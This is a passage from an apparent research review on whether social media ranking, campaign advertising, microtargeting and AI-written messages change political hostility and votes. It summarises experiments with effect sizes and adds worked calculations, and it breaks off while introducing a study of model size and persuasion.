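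In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a larger and longer test, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, one added reliable news, and another promoted constructive posts while demoting insults and moral outrage. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers' main index of hostility fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, and support for political violence did not detectably change.

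Promoting constructive posts alone had no clear effect on hostility. Demoting outrage as well reduced hostility by a statistically significant 0.04 standard deviations, though the difference between these two versions could be due to chance. Adding news worked about equally well, so demoting outrage is not the only way to reduce hostility. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones, so all the effects were probably smaller than a full change of ranking would have produced.

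These effects are much smaller than critics of social media often fear, but they are not small compared with the long-term trend. Stray and colleagues estimate that the gap between how warmly Americans feel toward their own party and toward the other has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of widening.

### Does hostility keep people on the site?

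Showing people fewer hostile posts seems to reduce engagement modestly at most, which suggests that outrage is not the key to engagement. In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found that it did not significantly change time spent or rates of liking and sharing. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. In the version published in *Science* in 2025, according to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they responded slightly more often to the posts they saw.

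In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings together reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Either X was optimising for something besides time, or its ranking did not maximise time very well. Similarly, in a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed produced more engagement than the ranked one in about a third of months. Better ranking might therefore hold more attention than current systems do, without necessarily using more outrage. In another experiment, described in Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), demoting toxic posts and very frequent posters did not reduce people's enjoyment of the platform.

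### Likes can teach people to express outrage

A feed can also change what people write, because people tend to repeat what is rewarded with likes and shares. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested this on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They used 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to train software to recognise moral outrage. Then they examined whether users expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets had done well, allowing for how much each person usually tweeted and for the response to their other tweets.

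When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, that user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. The effect was smaller for people with a longer history of tweeting, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers reward. It was also smaller for people in politically extreme networks, who expressed more outrage to begin with and could learn what was normal there just by reading their feeds.

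These data can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each on a simulated Twitter. In each of 30 rounds, participants tried to earn likes by posting one of two political tweets, one outraged and one neutral. When outraged tweets earned more likes on average, people increasingly chose them. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those instead. What people learn to post therefore depends on what earns likes, and a ranking algorithm affects that by deciding how many people see each post.

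This lets the feed get past the limit of its pool of posts. The software favours posts that get responses, the writers of those posts get more likes, and they then write more posts of the same kind. There is some evidence for each step, but none of these studies measured the whole loop on a real platform. The shrinking effect among experienced users suggests that an individual's learning levels off, in which case their outrage would rise and then hold steady.

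### Do people get tired of outrage?

Habituation means responding less to something after repeated exposure. If habituation were strong, a feed would need increasingly provocative posts to produce the same anger. Testing this directly would require showing people a feed whose hostility stayed constant for months and tracking whether their anger declined. The experiments above did not do this, and the indirect evidence is limited.

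Piccardi and colleagues found effects on anger while people were scrolling but none in the survey after the experiment, and concluded that the effects were probably short-lived. That survey asked people to recall how often they had felt each emotion over the previous week and answer on a five-point scale, so it may have been too coarse to detect a change. Even if the anger faded within hours, the next hostile post could provoke it again just as strongly.

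Avoidance should lead people to use the site less, and so far there is little sign of that. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who moved to X's ranked feed were 5 percentage points less likely to have cut down their use of X over the seven weeks than people who stayed on the chronological one. People spent more time on X under Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings, which might mean that hostile posts had been driving some people away. Piccardi and colleagues' published result, also on X, points in the opposite direction.

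People may also tire of feeling outrage while continuing to express it. Brady and colleagues raise this possibility because their software detects outrage in text but can't determine whether the writer is angry. Someone who has learned that outrage earns likes could keep expressing it long after the feeling has worn off, and a count of angry posts wouldn't show the fatigue.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

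The main objection to the small and null results is that each experiment changed the feeds of only a small fraction of a platform's users. If engagement ranking has made politicians and journalists more combative, participants with chronological feeds still see the combative posts and still live in a country with those politicians. The control and treated groups would then be affected almost equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, and accept that it also applies to their own audit.

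A simple calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose ranking directly makes each user 2 degrees colder towards the other party. Colder users then post and share more hostile messages, which pass on a fraction r of that change to other people, who pass on the same fraction again. The total is

2 + 2r + 2r² + … = 2 / (1 − r)

The total is 4 degrees if r is 0.5 and 20 degrees if r is 0.9. An experiment on scattered individuals measures only the first 2 degrees. Different assumptions about r could explain the whole disagreement about society-wide effects, and these experiments were not designed to measure it.

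Stray and colleagues give reasons to think r is above zero. They cite experiments in which less polarised users liked and shared less polarising content, and earlier work in which creators changed their behaviour in response to ranking algorithms. Politicians also have an incentive to mention opponents, since posts by members of Congress that do so get shared more. But r could be small, because angry posts compete with each other for readers' time. Some readers may also respond to hostility by leaving the conversation, so they would pass on less of it.

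Ranked feeds may have sped up the rise in hostility between American parties, but they can't have started it. According to Stray and colleagues' figures, that hostility has been rising for forty years, while Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016.

Platforms sometimes change the feed for everyone. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines a 2016 update that favoured posts from friends and family and a 2021 update that made political news less visible. Changes like these reach politicians and the media as well as ordinary users. But without an unaffected comparison group, a later change in attitudes could equally be due to an election or a pandemic. A company could solve this by introducing a new ranking in some randomly chosen regions months before the others, and surveying people in both groups of regions.

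## Campaign advertising and canvassing

Unlike social media companies, election campaigns set out to change votes, and American campaigns hire professionals and spend heavily to do it. Their results are a baseline for what skilled people achieve with leaflets, phone calls, television ads and doorstep conversations.

### Minimal effects in general elections

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 existing field studies with nine new ones, run with Working America, a labour organisation that canvasses door to door. In the new studies, canvassers gave some voters a political pitch and others a placebo message. The voters later filled in a survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, so they had little reason to connect it with the visit.

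Existing studies of contact within two months of a general election gave a best estimate of about 1 voter persuaded in 800, and the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data was 1 in 175. Kalla and Broockman added their own studies, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact, and estimated that phone calls and doorstep conversations had an average effect of 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). This rules out an average effect of 2 points but not one of 1 point, which could still decide a close election.

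Bad canvassing does not explain the result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Kalla and Broockman argue that a general election ballot shows each candidate's party, which is all most voters need to choose. By the final weeks, voters have also heard from the news most of what a canvasser could tell them.

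Campaign contact well before an election can raise a candidate's support, but the effect fades. In late August 2016, canvassing in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 pp, but the effect was gone by election day. Television ads for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 pp many months before an election, but the effect disappeared within a week. Mailers in state legislative races raised support by 3 pp when campaigns sent them months ahead, but a later survey of the same voters found no remaining effect. The same mailers had no clear effect when they arrived close to election day.

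Television ads also have small effects when researchers make sure that people watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads in 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, some people saw campaign ads and others saw an ad for car insurance. The average campaign ad moved voting intentions by 0.7 pp in the direction its sponsor wanted, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It also moved people's opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant effect.

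Coppock and colleagues also tested whether ads had larger effects on some people or in some settings. They found little difference between Democrats, Republicans and independents, between ads from candidates and from outside groups, or between primaries and the general election. But these comparisons are less precise than the overall average. For example, the estimated effect on voting intentions was 1.7 pp lower in battleground states, with a plausible range from 3.7 pp lower to 0.3 pp higher. The experiments also measured the effect of one extra viewing in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands of ads, and many small effects could add up. However, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share in a field test of online ads that people saw more than 1.1 million times.

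### Where campaigns change more minds

Persuasion is easier when voters cannot rely on a party label. In Kalla and Broockman's analysis, campaigns on ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy, moved votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). In primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, the average was 4.5 points, but the interval was wider (−1.4 to 10.4).

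Little-known candidates also seem to gain more. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left leaflets about the race for governor and a state Supreme Court race with no parties listed on the ballot. The leaflets raised support by about 9 pp in the court race and 3 to 4 pp in the governor's race. The court estimate could be off by 8 pp either way, so the evidence is only suggestive.

A campaign can also look for persuadable voters individually. In one experiment, a campaign surveyed voters, picked out those it judged persuadable, and wrote to them about an opponent's unpopular position. This moved votes by 3.9 percentage points. Most voters do not answer such surveys, so the method cannot reach many people.

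Deep canvassing is a longer doorstep conversation in which the canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences and listens without judging. In a 2016 experiment in Miami, Broockman and Kalla found that conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In later experiments on attitudes to immigrants, they found that arguments alone had no effect, but adding an exchange of personal stories to the same conversations had a small effect that lasted at least four months. These experiments measured attitudes to a group of people and to policies, so they do not contradict the near-zero effects on votes for party candidates. They suggest that changing the form of a conversation can matter more than improving its arguments.

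### How much ads differ, and whether experts can tell

How much campaigns can gain from better ads depends on how much ads differ in their effects. The best evidence on this comes from Swayable, a company that tests ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed its complete archive of video ads for candidates in the 2018 and 2020 elections, which covered 617 ads in 146 experiments with about 500,000 participants. Because the archive included every test, campaigns could not hide the ads that failed. Four authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which benefits if testing looks worthwhile, but researchers outside the company did the analysis.

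In each experiment, people watched either a campaign ad or a public service announcement and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The ads' measured effects differed partly by chance, so Hewitt and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the true effects, which is the variation beyond what chance would produce.

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects |
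|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 pp | 1.42 pp |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.18 pp | 0.47 pp |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.85 pp | 0.34 pp |

An ad one standard deviation above the average is therefore roughly 40 to 60% more persuasive than the average ad. The presidential ads had the smallest effects, which fits the idea that ads sway voters less when the candidates are well known.

Political professionals are poor at predicting which messages will persuade people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects of 172 written messages on 21 issues. Both groups did barely better than chance. Experience did not help, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*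 (2024). The researchers measured each message's effect using fewer than 400 answers, so some of the apparent mistakes may be measurement errors.

Experts may do better at other tasks. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive*, a study of attempts to strengthen democratic attitudes, found that practitioners were better at predicting which attempts would work best, while academics were better at spotting the worst.

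### Do angry or attacking ads work better?

Hewitt and colleagues had assistants rate each ad for features that theorists or campaign staff think important, such as whether it attacked the opponent, tried to arouse anger or enthusiasm, or gave new facts. Neither anger nor a negative tone predicted success consistently across elections. Pushiness was the only feature that reliably predicted any outcome. In 2020, pushier ads did more to improve people's opinion of the candidate, though not their likelihood of voting for them. The main features together explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on votes in one set of elections and nothing in another, so the features that worked one year would be a poor guide to what works the next.

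Coppock and colleagues found a similar result in the 2016 experiments, where attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones. For voting intentions, the estimate favoured attack ads by 2.8 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from −0.3 to 5.9, so the study does not rule out a large advantage. Hewitt and colleagues cite an older analysis of 111 findings in which negative campaigning had, on average, no effect on vote choice.

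Campaigns chose the tone of their own ads and may have used anger where they expected it to work. Ads with different tones also differ in other ways. Still, if anger were a powerful and general way to win votes, 617 real ads should have shown a clearer pattern.

### The best of N ads

A campaign that cannot predict which ad will work can make many, test them and run the one that performs best. AI makes this cheaper because a language model can write thousands of scripts in a day.

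Suppose the true effects of possible ads follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, as in the earlier example of a feed choosing the most provocative post. The share of ads more than x standard deviations above the average then falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N ads should lie near the point that only one ad in N exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N), so the best ad's effect is roughly s × √(2 ln N) above the average.

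This rule overstates the gain, especially for small N, because the tail of a bell curve is somewhat thinner than e^(−x²/2). The estimates below use the exact expected maximum for the number of ads and assume that the tests identify the best ad without error.

| Ads tested | √(2 ln N) | Exact value | Best ad, 2020 presidential | Best ad, other 2020 races | Best ad, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
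| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 pp | 1.2 pp | 2.3 pp |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 pp | 1.9 pp | 4.5 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 pp | 2.7 pp | 6.9 pp |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 2.5 pp | 3.5 pp | 9.2 pp |

In the presidential race, testing ten ads instead of one adds 0.52 percentage points. The average gain per tenfold increase then falls to 0.29 points between ten and a thousand ads, and to 0.18 points between a thousand and a million.

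How much ads differ in their effects matters more than how many are tested. Testing ten ads in the 2018 races and picking the best would gain 2.2 pp over the average ad, while doing the same with a million ads in the 2020 presidential race would gain 1.7 pp. The spread of effects is uncertain. For the presidential ads, it could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.50 pp, which would put the total effect of the best of a million between 1.5 and 3.3 pp.

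All these effects were measured in surveys that people answered right after watching. Effects in real campaigns are far smaller, because viewers pay less attention and forget. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* reports an average effect of 1.51 pp in the 2020 surveys on races below the presidency and 0.015 pp in the field, a ratio of about 100 to 1. If the same ratio held for exceptional ads, the best of a million ads would move votes in those races by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

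### Why noisy tests gain less

Real tests contain error, so the ad that scores highest is partly good and partly lucky. If the error in each ad's measured effect has a standard deviation of e, the expected gain becomes

gain = s × (exact value for N) × s / √(s² + e²)

The last fraction is 1 when the tests are perfect and approaches 0 when they are mostly noise. The presidential ads averaged about 700 viewers each. If individual answers typically lie 30 points from the average, the error e is about 1.1 pp, three times the true spread of 0.34. The fraction is then 0.29, and picking the best of ten ads gains 0.15 pp instead of 0.52. Campaigns can reduce the error by adjusting for each viewer's party and earlier opinions, so well-designed tests should do better.

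With a fixed number of viewers, testing more ads can reduce the gain. Under the same assumptions, a campaign that splits 100,000 viewers among ten presidential ads gains 0.39 pp. If it splits them among a hundred ads, it gains 0.29 pp, and among a thousand only 0.12 pp, because each ad has too few viewers to show how well it works. Getting 90% of the possible gain would take about 33,000 viewers per ad, or 33 billion for a million ads, which is four times the world's population. A campaign could manage with far fewer by dropping weak ads early. AI makes ads cheap to write, but it would also have to predict people's reactions accurately to make a search of this size practical.

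Testing ads on an ordinary scale still wins votes. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that spends $200 on television advertising for each vote it gains, $15,000 to make each ad and $2.50 for each test viewer. The best plan was to spend 10 to 13% of the media budget on making and testing ads. Compared with no testing, this won about 1,600 more votes (roughly 30%) for a campaign with $1 million and about 15,200 more (roughly 60%) for one with $5 million. The simulation assumes that ads that do better in surveys also do better on television by the same proportion, which nobody has properly tested. Ads that do well at first might also be the ones people forget soonest.

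### What a new kind of message would change

The calculation assumes that every new ad comes from the same bell curve as the old ones, which is reasonable if AI writes more scripts of the kind campaigns already use. A different kind of message could have a higher average effect or a wider spread, and the archive would then be a poor guide to its limits. Deep canvassing is one example from human campaigning, since adding personal stories produced an effect where arguments alone had none. A long conversation with an AI system that can answer any objection may be another, because a video ad cannot respond to viewers.

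The bell curve could also misstate how common extremely effective ads are. The archive has only a few hundred ads per set of elections, too few to measure how often an ad falls five standard deviations above the average. If the curve had the same standard deviation but thinned out more slowly at the extremes (as e^(−x√2) instead of e^(−x²/2)), the best of a million ads would lie 9.7 standard deviations above the average instead of 4.9. In the presidential race, that would raise the best ad's effect from 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points, which is still far from mass conversion.

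### When opponents cancel each other out

In most contested elections, both sides try to persuade the same voters, so their gains partly cancel out. A review of experiments, *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, found that evidence of a policy's success raises support for it about as much as evidence of its failure lowers support. Each message can also be less persuasive when voters have heard the other side's answer to it.

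Kalla and Broockman's near-zero result, however, means that the contact itself had almost no effect, not that the other side's efforts cancelled it out. An opponent who did not know which voters the campaign had contacted could not have replied only to them, so the other side's efforts affected the contacted voters and the control group about equally.

Where messages work, one side can keep an advantage if it has a better method. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers in text conversations, and suggests that contests between rivals could come to depend on who has the most capable AI. For ads, a large technical lead makes surprisingly little difference. If one presidential campaign could run the best of a million ads and its opponent only the best of ten, its advantage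 would be 1.1 percentage points in a survey and perhaps a hundredth of a point in the field.

Even when both sides can use the same method, its effects may not cancel out, because a better method gains more votes for the side with more money. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulation, a campaign with $5 million wins 25,000 votes without testing its ads and one with $1 million wins 5,000, a gap of 20,000. When both test their ads, the gap grows to about 33,600.

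An advantage can also last if the other side lacks the time or money to reply. A message that arrives in the last days of a campaign leaves little time for a reply or for its effect to fade. Late messages rarely have much effect in a general election between two parties. The risk is greater in a primary or a ballot measure campaign, where late persuasion does work and sometimes only one side can afford to advertise.

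## Microtargeted political messages

In political campaigns, microtargeting means deciding which voters to contact, which mainly saves money, and what to tell each of them, which might be more persuasive than showing everyone the ad that works best on average. People who fear that AI will find each voter's weak spot are mostly worried about the choice of message.

### What Cambridge Analytica did

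Much of that fear dates from the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that closed in 2018. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed it had swayed voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, as Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) recount in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*.

In a final letter to Parliament, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), described what its investigators had found on Cambridge Analytica's computers. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had built a Facebook personality quiz app that about 300,000 people used. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan predicted people's personalities from the pages they had liked, and his company supplied Cambridge Analytica with data on about 30 million American voters. Cambridge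 Analytica matched this data to voter files and consumer records it had bought, predicted each person's political leanings, and looked for clusters of similar people to show ads to.

The ICO found that the company mostly used free, well-known software, not special technology. It advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The company's predictions had some success with people whose data had trained the models but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its own staff were sceptical. The ICO suspected that the 2016 US presidential campaign had used some of Kogan's data, but it could not link specific data to any part of a campaign. Nobody could have used the data in the Brexit referendum, because it covered American voters.

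These findings leave open whether the ads persuaded anyone, because the ICO was investigating how the company handled personal data.

### Ads matched to personality

The best-known field evidence for personality targeting comes from ads for cosmetics and phone games. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) used a database of personality tests to find Facebook likes that go with particular traits. People who liked "Stargate", for instance, tended to be introverted. The researchers then targeted Facebook ads at people with those likes.

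In the largest experiment, a beauty retailer's ads reached 3.1 million British women. Some ads were designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and each kind went to both groups. The table shows purchases per 100,000 women reached, calculated from the published counts.

| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women | 11.4 | 14.4 |

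Women who saw a matching ad were 54% more likely to buy than women who saw a mismatched one, a difference of about five purchases per 100,000 women.

But a retailer that doesn't tailor its ads would show everyone the same kind, not mismatched ones. Showing the introverted ads to both audiences would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, against 15.1 with matched ads. That makes the gain from tailoring 11%, which could be due to chance because the whole campaign led to only 390 purchases.

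In a second experiment, with a crossword app, matching the ad to the audience raised installations by 31% compared with mismatching. But the ad for conventional people did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so the company could have shown it to everyone without losing installations.

Another problem is that Facebook influenced who saw each ad. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but the platform's software decided which members saw an ad, and such software favours people who are likely to respond. The introverts who saw one ad may therefore have differed from the introverts who saw the other. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes research concluding that platform tests comparing several ads do not support causal conclusions the way randomised experiments do. Advertisers can still use them to predict which ad will do best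 on the same platform with the same settings. The 2017 results may be a fair guide to sales on Facebook without showing that matching ads to personality caused those sales.

### Tests with political messages

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), whose work MIT News describes, tested ads on one group of people and used machine learning to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. They then compared ads chosen this way with ads a campaign might realistically choose without regard to the viewer's traits, including the one that had done best overall. In the first experiment, tailoring made the ads at least 70% more effective on average. If an untailored ad moved people by 2 percentage points, for example, a 70% improvement would add 1.4 points.

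However, most of that advantage came from one of the two policies tested. The gain was also smaller in a second experiment, where people's traits determined which policy they received a message about. Targeting on one trait worked as well as targeting on several.

A language model can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from a stock of ads. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own traits, such as age and party. Others read one tailored to the wrong traits, or one with no tailoring. The average effects, compared with a control group, were:

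- 6.20 pp for the untailored message
- 4.83 pp for the correctly tailored message
- 3.12 pp for the wrongly tailored message

The difference between the untailored and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance. Tailoring messages to more traits had no clear effect either, with an estimated gain of 0.13 percentage points per trait. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most convincing arguments may depend on the issue rather than the reader. GPT-4's output may also reflect mistaken or stereotyped views of what particular groups believe, in which case a better model might write more persuasive tailored messages.

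These results also show that the apparent benefit of tailoring depends heavily on the comparison. Correctly tailored messages appeared 55% more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones, almost the same advantage that Matz and colleagues found for matched ads over mismatched ones. Yet the untailored message was at least as persuasive as either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also reports no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one, although AI messages in general moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

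Simchon and colleagues did find an advantage for tailored ads, but they used a different measure. In four studies, about 2,850 British participants rated how persuasive political ads seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured each person's openness to experience, which is roughly a preference for novelty over convention, and used a language model to estimate the level of openness each ad would suit. With real Facebook ads, ratings fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between ad and person. With ads that ChatGPT had rewritten for more or less open people, the drop was 0.03 points. With the older GPT-3, it was 0.01, which was not clearly different from zero. GPT-3's rewrites had barely changed how well the ads suited each type of person, so ChatGPT's greater skill at tailoring did make some difference.

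Simchon and colleagues calculate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they count anyone who rates an ad above the middle of the scale as persuaded, even if that person's political opinions stay the same. They defend using such ratings by citing earlier research, but the correlation it found with attitudes or intentions was only moderate, at 0.41. With a matching effect this small, a campaign might gain more by choosing better ads for everyone. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners are bad at judging how an ad will affect people unlike themselves, so they probably miss a lot of persuasive effect when they choose which ads to run.

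The matching effect does seem robust, though. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, people still rated matching ads as more persuasive after a warning. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that after seeing an AI-written ad for extraverts, people said they would pay $33 more for an iPhone for each additional standard deviation of extraversion, although they did not have to buy the phone.

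### The debate experiment

A study by Salvi and colleagues (2025) seems to show a much larger benefit. Participants debated online with another person or with GPT-4, and some opponents received details about the participant, such as age, education and politics. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this as evidence that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%.

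However, the 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to human opponents without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. GPT-4 without the data did not clearly outperform people, which gives some reason to think the data helped, but with only 900 participants, the experiment could not measure precisely how much.

An 81% increase in odds is also smaller than it sounds. If 30% of people would otherwise have moved towards their opponent's view, this increase would raise that share to about 44%.

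### The largest test

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied conversations between AI models and 76,977 British adults. They tried three ways of personalising the AI's arguments:

- They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and a written explanation of it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political details.
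- They trained a second model to use all this information to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the AI sent that reply.

Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. This is small compared with the conversations' average effect of 9.4 points. The researchers had enough participants to detect a gain too small for most earlier studies to find.

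Adapting to people may still help in conversation. Even without a profile, a chatbot reads what the participant writes and can answer their particular objections. The experiment measured only how much it helps to have extra information in advance, or training in how to use it.

### When people respond alike

Tailoring can help only if different messages work best for different people. Suppose half of voters are renters and half are homeowners, and a campaign for a housing policy has one message about cost and one about fairness. The table shows three ways the groups might respond, in percentage points.

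| Responses | Cost message (renters / owners) | Fairness message (renters / owners) | Best single message | Best message for each group | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 6 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Somewhat different | 6 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Very different | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

In the first row, renters are easier to persuade than owners, but the cost message works better on both groups. Even an AI that understood every voter perfectly would gain nothing by choosing between these two messages voter by voter.

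Putting voters in the wrong group reduces the gain further. In the second row, a voter who gets the message meant for the other group moves by 4 pp. If the campaign's data put only 60% of voters in the right group, the average effect would be 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.9 pp. That is slightly less than the effect of sending everyone the cost message, so targeting based on inaccurate predictions like Cambridge Analytica's could make a campaign less persuasive.

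Political messages seem to affect different people in mostly similar ways. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research that found broadly similar effects across demographic groups, and Coppock and colleagues' ad experiments suggested the same. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) contrasts the small, uniform effects of political ads with claims that microtargeting can swing elections.

The calculation for choosing the best of several ads can be extended to cover tailoring. Suppose a campaign tests ten ads on two equally large groups, and the ads' effects within each group vary as much as those of the 2020 presidential ads, with a standard deviation of 0.34 pp. Let ρ be the correlation between an ad's effects on the two groups. The best of ten ads is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. An ad's average effect across both groups varies less than its effect on one group,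 by a factor of √((1 + ρ)/2), so there is less to gain from choosing one ad for everybody. The extra gain from choosing separately for each group is

0.34 × 1.54 × (1 − √((1 + ρ)/2))

The gain from tailoring is 0.01 percentage points if the correlation between the groups' responses is 0.9, 0.07 if it is 0.5, and 0.15 if the responses are unrelated. With a very large number of groups, the gain at a correlation of 0.5 would rise to 0.15 points. Tailoring would help more where ads differ more in their effects, which may be why it worked well for one of the policies in Tappin and colleagues' study.

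People differ much more in what angers them than in what persuades them. A post that insults Republicans will anger many Republicans and please many Democrats, so knowing a reader's party is very useful for provoking either reaction. The small gains from tailoring messages in persuasion experiments are therefore weak evidence about how much personal data can help a feed provoke anger.

### Would much richer data help?

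Groups with the same average response can contain people who respond very differently. Suppose the cost message moves half the people in every age group by 8 pp and the other half by 2 pp, while the fairness message does the reverse. Both messages would average 5 pp in every age group, so a researcher comparing age groups would conclude that everyone responds alike. But an AI that could tell the two halves apart would gain 3 pp by sending each half the message that moves it more, as in the last row of the table.

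An assistant with access to years of someone's private messages might be able to do that. The messages could show that a voter had spent two years fighting a landlord, or which friend's opinion she trusts. The assistant could also try one argument and, if it failed, try a different one next month. The experiments above used much less information about each person. Matz and colleagues relied on a single like, and Simchon and colleagues on one personality trait. Adding demographic traits failed to help, but that is weak evidence about private messages, because a person's ninth trait may add almost nothing to the first eight.

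Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues provide better evidence against this argument. They gave their models participants' own reasons for holding an opinion, which seem more useful for changing it than age or income, yet the gain was still below 1 percentage point.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat richer data over a longer period. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. Another had a profile based on a survey about the person's life, interests and psychology, which typically took 26 minutes. A third had no personal information.

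Participants noticed the personalisation but did not feel closer to the personalised chatbots. After the first session, they were less willing to take advice from those chatbots than from the impersonal one, by 0.35 standard deviations for the version with memory and 0.41 for the one with a profile. The difference narrowed over the week. The researchers suggest that the memory version's instructions on how to personalise may have been responsible. Knowing too much about people can't fully explain the difference, because that version had nothing to remember on the first day.

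Other results give some support to the worry about long relationships. People felt closer to all three chatbots as the week went on and became more willing to take their advice. In an exploratory analysis, the amount people revealed about themselves grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory, which would give such a system more personal information to use over time. But the chatbots were giving relationship advice, not trying to change anyone's politics, and the interactions lasted only five days. A closer test would recruit volunteers willing to share years of messages and have the same model argue for a policy with all of them over several months, giving it access to the messages of only half.

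## Larger language models as political persuaders

Personal data has so far added little to AI's persuasiveness, so a large increase would have to come from another source, and model size is one obvious candidate. Developers have improved language models at most tasks by giving them more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and by training them on more text. Researchers can test whether this also makes models more persuasive by giving small and large models the same persuasion task and measuring how much each one changes people's views.

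### One message from each of 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested how model size affects the persuasiveness of written messages on ten American policy issues, such as assisted suicide and border restrictions. They gave 22 openly available models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, the same brief training in following instructions, so that the models differed mainly in size. They added two leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each issue, for a total of 720. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read one of these messages, a human-written message or no message, and then gave their opinion of the policy.

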